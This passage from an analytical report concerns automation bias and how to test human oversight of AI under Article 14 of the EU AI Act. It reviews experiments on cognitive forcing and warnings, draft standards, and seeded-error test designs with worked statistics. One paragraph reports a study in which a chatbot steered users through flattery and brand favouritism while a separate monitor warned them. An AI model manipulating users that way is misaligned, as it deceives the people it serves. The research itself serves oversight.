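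Forcing designs may also be unpopular. On five-point scales, participants rated them as significantly more complex than the plain designs (2.95 against 2.64). Participants also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. More importantly, people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

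Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called "need for cognition"). They split participants at the median score on a four-question scale. Forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% in the high-scoring half and from 50% to 37% in the low-scoring half, where the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing benefits the first group more, but the evidence is fairly weak. They report no test of the difference between the two reductions, and both halves improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Still, a provider that tests forcing on unusually motivated volunteers might overestimate its effect on ordinary staff.

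### Later tests of forcing

Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) showed people only part of an explanation, so that they had to complete the reasoning themselves. This reduced over-reliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. However, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partial explanations in this work were less effective than showing the complete solution. That would fit the account based on the effort of checking, because a complete path is easier to verify than half of one.

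Forcing has also failed in a setting closer to the decisions that Article 14 is meant to protect. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 participants, who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, none of the designs reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that pausing helps only if people can then find evidence against the recommendation. Someone who looks again at a plate may see the rice that the AI missed, but a patient's file may not settle whether the patient will become violent.

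Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment suggests that a well-timed warning can reduce over-reliance without forcing people to reflect. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn them when it detected this. Without the program, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of detection reduced this to 53.7%, a significant drop. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot show that requiring a response did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

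Participants' reported awareness of the manipulation did not differ significantly between the groups, and 80% of them never flagged a manipulative message. The plain warnings therefore changed what people did without making them measurably more aware. A test for Article 14(4)(b) based only on overseers' reported awareness would have missed the effect of these warnings, the only intervention that worked.

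The table below gives the effects where experimenters measured over-reliance, or where their results imply it. Arrows show the change from the comparison condition.

| Feature | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for the AI's answer (Bansal and colleagues) | Rose on beer reviews and LSAT questions, fell on book reviews | Fell on beer reviews and LSAT questions | AI about as accurate as the participants; comparison with confidence alone |
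| Highlighted path (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fell in large mazes, no clear change in small or medium ones | No separate measure; overall accuracy rose in large mazes | Every wrong answer came with a visible mistake |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | About 28% → 33% | Choice of ingredient; AI right 75% of the time; comparison with plain explanations |
| Highlighting of uncertain words (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48%, possibly by chance | LSAT questions with half the advice wrong; little change in over-reliance on the estimation task |

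## How to run and judge an over-reliance test for Article 14

The same feature can reduce over-reliance in one task and have no effect in another, so a provider cannot rely on a published experiment to show that the feature works in its own product. It has to test the feature in its own interface, with the kind of people who will use it. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to call for some kind of test.

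### The draft standard and the Spanish guideline

The contents page from DIN, the German standards body, lists "Awareness of automation bias" as clause 5.5.1 and "Testing for automation bias" as clause 5.5.2. Both clauses and the one after them start on page 21, so the two together fill less than a page. The contents page does not show whether clause 5.5.2 requires a trial with people, how large the trial must be or what counts as passing. But the separate heading for testing suggests that the drafters do not think it is enough to tell overseers about the bias.

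DIN's public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, and the text is still a draft. Two weeks later, the Act's only harmonised standard covered quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast route for late AI standards. If a draft does well in the enquiry, the European standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do so here, the first edition may contain clause 5.5.2 much as it stood in August.

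In a non-binding guideline last revised in December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends two measures for Article 14(4)(b): training, and a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff catch the errors. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose. The mode should work only in test environments, because staff could act on a deliberate error in live use.

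This is the outline of a seeded-error test, but the guideline specifies neither a number of cases nor a pass mark. It also does not call for a count of the correct outputs that staff reject, so an official who challenged every grant the system proposed would catch all the seeded errors without the wrong rejections being counted. The only document it calls for from the provider on this point is a manual describing the mode, so a provider could follow the guideline without reporting any results.

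### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible compliance tests, from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that overseers have heard about over-reliance and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but the auditor may certify oversight that does not work. In an experiment, overseers use the system for a set time while the tester records which faulty outputs they catch. This shows whether oversight works, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not hold in another context.

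Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That trigger would miss some important failures. The item "overseers know about automation bias" can get a clear tick, yet in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who had only received a warning missed the first fault that the aid missed. It would be better to use the checklist for things an auditor can inspect, such as a stop button or a caseload limit in the instructions, and experiments for over-reliance, which an auditor can detect only by watching what people do.

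### Choosing the overseers and the baseline

The participants should come from the group that will oversee the product. Crowd workers are cheaper, but their results can mislead. They usually know less about the work, and even among the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the less experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Crowd workers may also have less reason to care about the answer, and in the maze studies, people over-relied less when a correct answer paid more.

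Both points suggest that crowd workers over-rely more than professionals, but a professional on the two-hundredth case of the week may look less closely than someone new to the task. A provider therefore cannot correct crowd workers' results by a fixed amount. A feature may also help only one group, since an explanation that a radiologist can check against a scan is of little use to someone who cannot read scans.

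*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get both suitable participants and an unaided baseline. The researchers recruited 28 pathology professionals, nearly all pathologists, and verified their jobs. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The gap avoids the cognitive forcing caused by asking for an answer just before showing the advice.

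The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, a participant whose unaided estimate had been correct followed wrong advice to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 others, correct advice led a participant to fix an initial mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This is not an over-reliance rate, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. The figure therefore shrinks as the AI gets more accurate, even if people accept its remaining mistakes just as readily. A standard would have to specify the denominator, or providers could make over-reliance look rare by including many correct outputs in the test.

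Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who estimates 24% one day might estimate 26% two weeks later without any advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would show how often this happens.

Participants assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They followed wrong advice across the threshold 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but in those cases their estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers acknowledge that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, which a countdown may not imitate well. A provider could instead run the test at the highest caseload its instructions allow.

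### Seeding the errors

If a system errs in 2% of cases, a tester needs 12,000 decisions to collect 240 natural errors. With seeded errors in a fifth of the cases, 1,200 decisions are enough.

The errors in the test should resemble those the system makes, because errors that a tester invents may be easier or harder to spot. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI and its own mistakes. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the images came from several datasets and it had been trained on only one. A provider can collect the mistakes its system made in earlier technical tests and show them to overseers more often than they would normally occur.

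Frequent errors can distort the result because people notice them and become wary. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the people who had only received a warning were much better at catching the aid's second missed fault than its first. A test with many seeded errors may therefore exaggerate under-reliance and underestimate over-reliance in real work, where an overseer can go weeks without seeing a mistake.

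Dratsch and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by making all the suggestions for the first 10 of 50 mammograms correct, so that the supposed AI product would seem credible. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists but not how often it does so in practice.

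A tester can use the same kind of error-free opening and separately report how many overseers accepted the first seeded error, before later errors made them more wary. That figure would be imprecise. With 30 overseers and an acceptance rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 percentage points either way.

Seeing errors during the test makes participants wary. Comparing two designs reduces this problem because both groups see the same errors, but it doesn't remove it. A design that reminds people to check may add little when they are already wary.

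The seeded errors should also include missing alerts, which can have a large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider wants to know whether a new feature improves its interface. It randomly assigns 30 overseers to the plain version and 30 to the version with the feature. Each overseer gets 40 yes-or-no cases, 8 of which are seeded errors.

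| | Plain version | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted (over-reliance) | 120 of 240 (50%) | 84 of 240 (35%) |
| Right outputs rejected (under-reliance) | 48 of 960 (5%) | about 115 of 960 (12%) |
| Final decisions correct | 86.0% | 83.4% |

The feature prevents 36 mistaken acceptances and causes about 67 mistaken rejections. A provider that reported only the first row could advertise a 30% cut in over-reliance even though decisions got worse.

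The accuracy figures hold only for a system that errs in 20% of cases, which was the tester's choice. If the AI errs in a share *e* of real cases and both rates stay the same, the feature improves accuracy only when

0.15 × *e* > 0.07 × (1 − *e*),

which means when *e* is above 0.07 / 0.22, or about 32%. Few providers would want to sell a yes-or-no system that errs so often.

This treats the two mistakes as equally bad. In 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate, the feature prevents 7.5 acceptances of wrong advice and adds 66.5 rejections of right advice. The feature is worth having only if accepting wrong advice is at least about nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice. With a 2% error rate, the ratio rises to about 23. In cancer screening, a ratio of nine may be realistic if accepting wrong advice delays treatment and rejecting right advice leads to one more scan. In hiring, either mistake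 can deny a suitable applicant an interview, so such a high ratio would be hard to defend. The provider should state and justify its ratio before the test so that it can't later pick one that makes the result look like a success.

The 15-point drop in over-reliance is uncertain. Each group's 240 decisions about seeded errors come from only 30 people making eight each, and someone who accepts one wrong output is likely to accept others. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the 240 decisions carry as much information as 240 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 100 independent ones. The 95% interval for the drop is then about 1.5 to 28.5 points. Ignoring the correlation would give about 6 to 24 points, which is too narrow. With the same correlation, the interval for the 7-point rise in under-reliance is about 0.4 to 13.6 points, so the break-even error rate of 32% is very rough.

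Recruiting more people improves precision more than giving each person more cases. With 60 overseers in each group, the interval for the drop in over-reliance narrows to about 5 to 25 points. Doubling the cases for the original 30 leaves it at about 3 to 27. Specialists are hard to recruit, though, and the studies by Dratsch and colleagues and by Rosbach and colleagues each had fewer than 30. At five minutes a case, the 2,400 decisions in the example would take 200 hours of professional time. That is a real cost for a small company, but probably a modest one compared with developing a medical device.

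### What a standard could ask for

A standard could name a feature that every system must have, set a maximum over-reliance rate, or require a documented test against a baseline.

A requirement for a specific feature is the easiest to check, but it would also give a presumption of conformity to products in which that feature does nothing. The draft standard is not specific to any sector, according to the British standards body BSI. No feature has worked across sectors. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment improved reliance on the law-school questions but not in the estimation task, and the highlighted path helped only in large mazes.

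A maximum rate of accepted errors means little unless everyone uses equally difficult cases, and a provider could pass by seeding obvious errors. It would also penalise some good systems. Suppose one system errs in 20% of cases and overseers accept 35% of its errors, while another errs in 2% and overseers accept 80%, because only the subtle errors remain. In 100 cases, overseers would accept 7 errors from the first system and an average of 1.6 from the second, but a 40% limit would pass the first and fail the second. Because of chance, a measured rate of 35% in a group like the one in the example also has a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 44%, so it would not show that the true rate was below 40%.

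A documented test against a baseline avoids these problems, because both groups see the same cases and the provider can use any feature that works. But a provider could compare its product with a deliberately poor interface, or run five tests and report only the best. The standard would need to specify the baseline, which could be the same product without the feature. It would also need to make the provider record the cases, the cost ratio and the analysis in advance, and disclose every test it ran. The results should include both rates with their intervals, and also how people perform without the AI, since they may do worse with it even when the feature works. This is the only one of the three requirements that would show whether a particular product's oversight measure works.

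Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat a test, and mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers. Following the Act's division of duties, the provider could repeat the comparison when it changes the interface or when an update changes the kind of errors the system makes, and deployers could use something like AESIA's forced-error mode for new staff.

### Proof, disputed answers and the state of research

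Laux and Ruschemeier think automation bias would be hard to prove in court because one decision is rarely enough to show it and re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias or look for signs of inattention in the timestamps of their decisions.

A test before launch avoids much of this difficulty because it measures how often people using the interface accept wrong outputs, which is what an assessor needs to know. It cannot establish that automation bias caused a particular refusal of asylum, but an expert witness in a later case could still use the result.

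Laux and Ruschemeier are also unsure how much a standardised test would prove. They point to the Implicit Association Test for unconscious bias, because psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. This objection applies less to a seeded-error test, which directly measures whether people accept wrong outputs, though people may still be more careful in a test than at work.

Their objection about cases without an agreed right answer is harder to address. They argue that in court proceedings, nothing outside the legal procedure can establish that a decision was correct. A tester can still plant factual errors, such as a misread date or a statement attributed to the wrong witness. But catching such errors is only part of the overseer's job, and a judge who catches them may still accept a bad recommendation about the outcome.

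For the rest, a tester can measure how far the advice moves people without deciding who is right. When the output is a number, the weight a person gives to the advice is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who changes their estimate from 20% to 30% after the AI suggests 40% has given the AI's suggestion a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the participant's own earlier estimate. For yes-or-no decisions, the tester could show two similar groups the same files with opposite recommendations. If 70% of participants refuse an application when the system recommends refusal and 40% do so when it recommends approval, the recommendation shifts the refusal rate by 30 points. The system is meant to influence decisions somewhat, so the tester cannot derive a pass mark from this measure.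 But a large shift would be worrying if the recommendation added no facts to the file.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standard refer to the "state of research" on automation bias, or preferably on human-AI interaction as a whole. Providers would then have to keep up with the science. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to find it too costly. Their alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

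Such a clause would keep the standard from prescribing a remedy that later research discredits, and it could cover under-reliance as well. On its own it would be too loose, because the evidence is so mixed that a provider could find support for almost any design. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and this clause would not change that. It would be more useful alongside a test, if it required providers to justify their choice of feature and test method from current research and to review both as the research changes. For example, a provider that adopted cognitive forcing after Buçinca and colleagues' positive result in 2021 would have to review that choice after the 2026 study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients.
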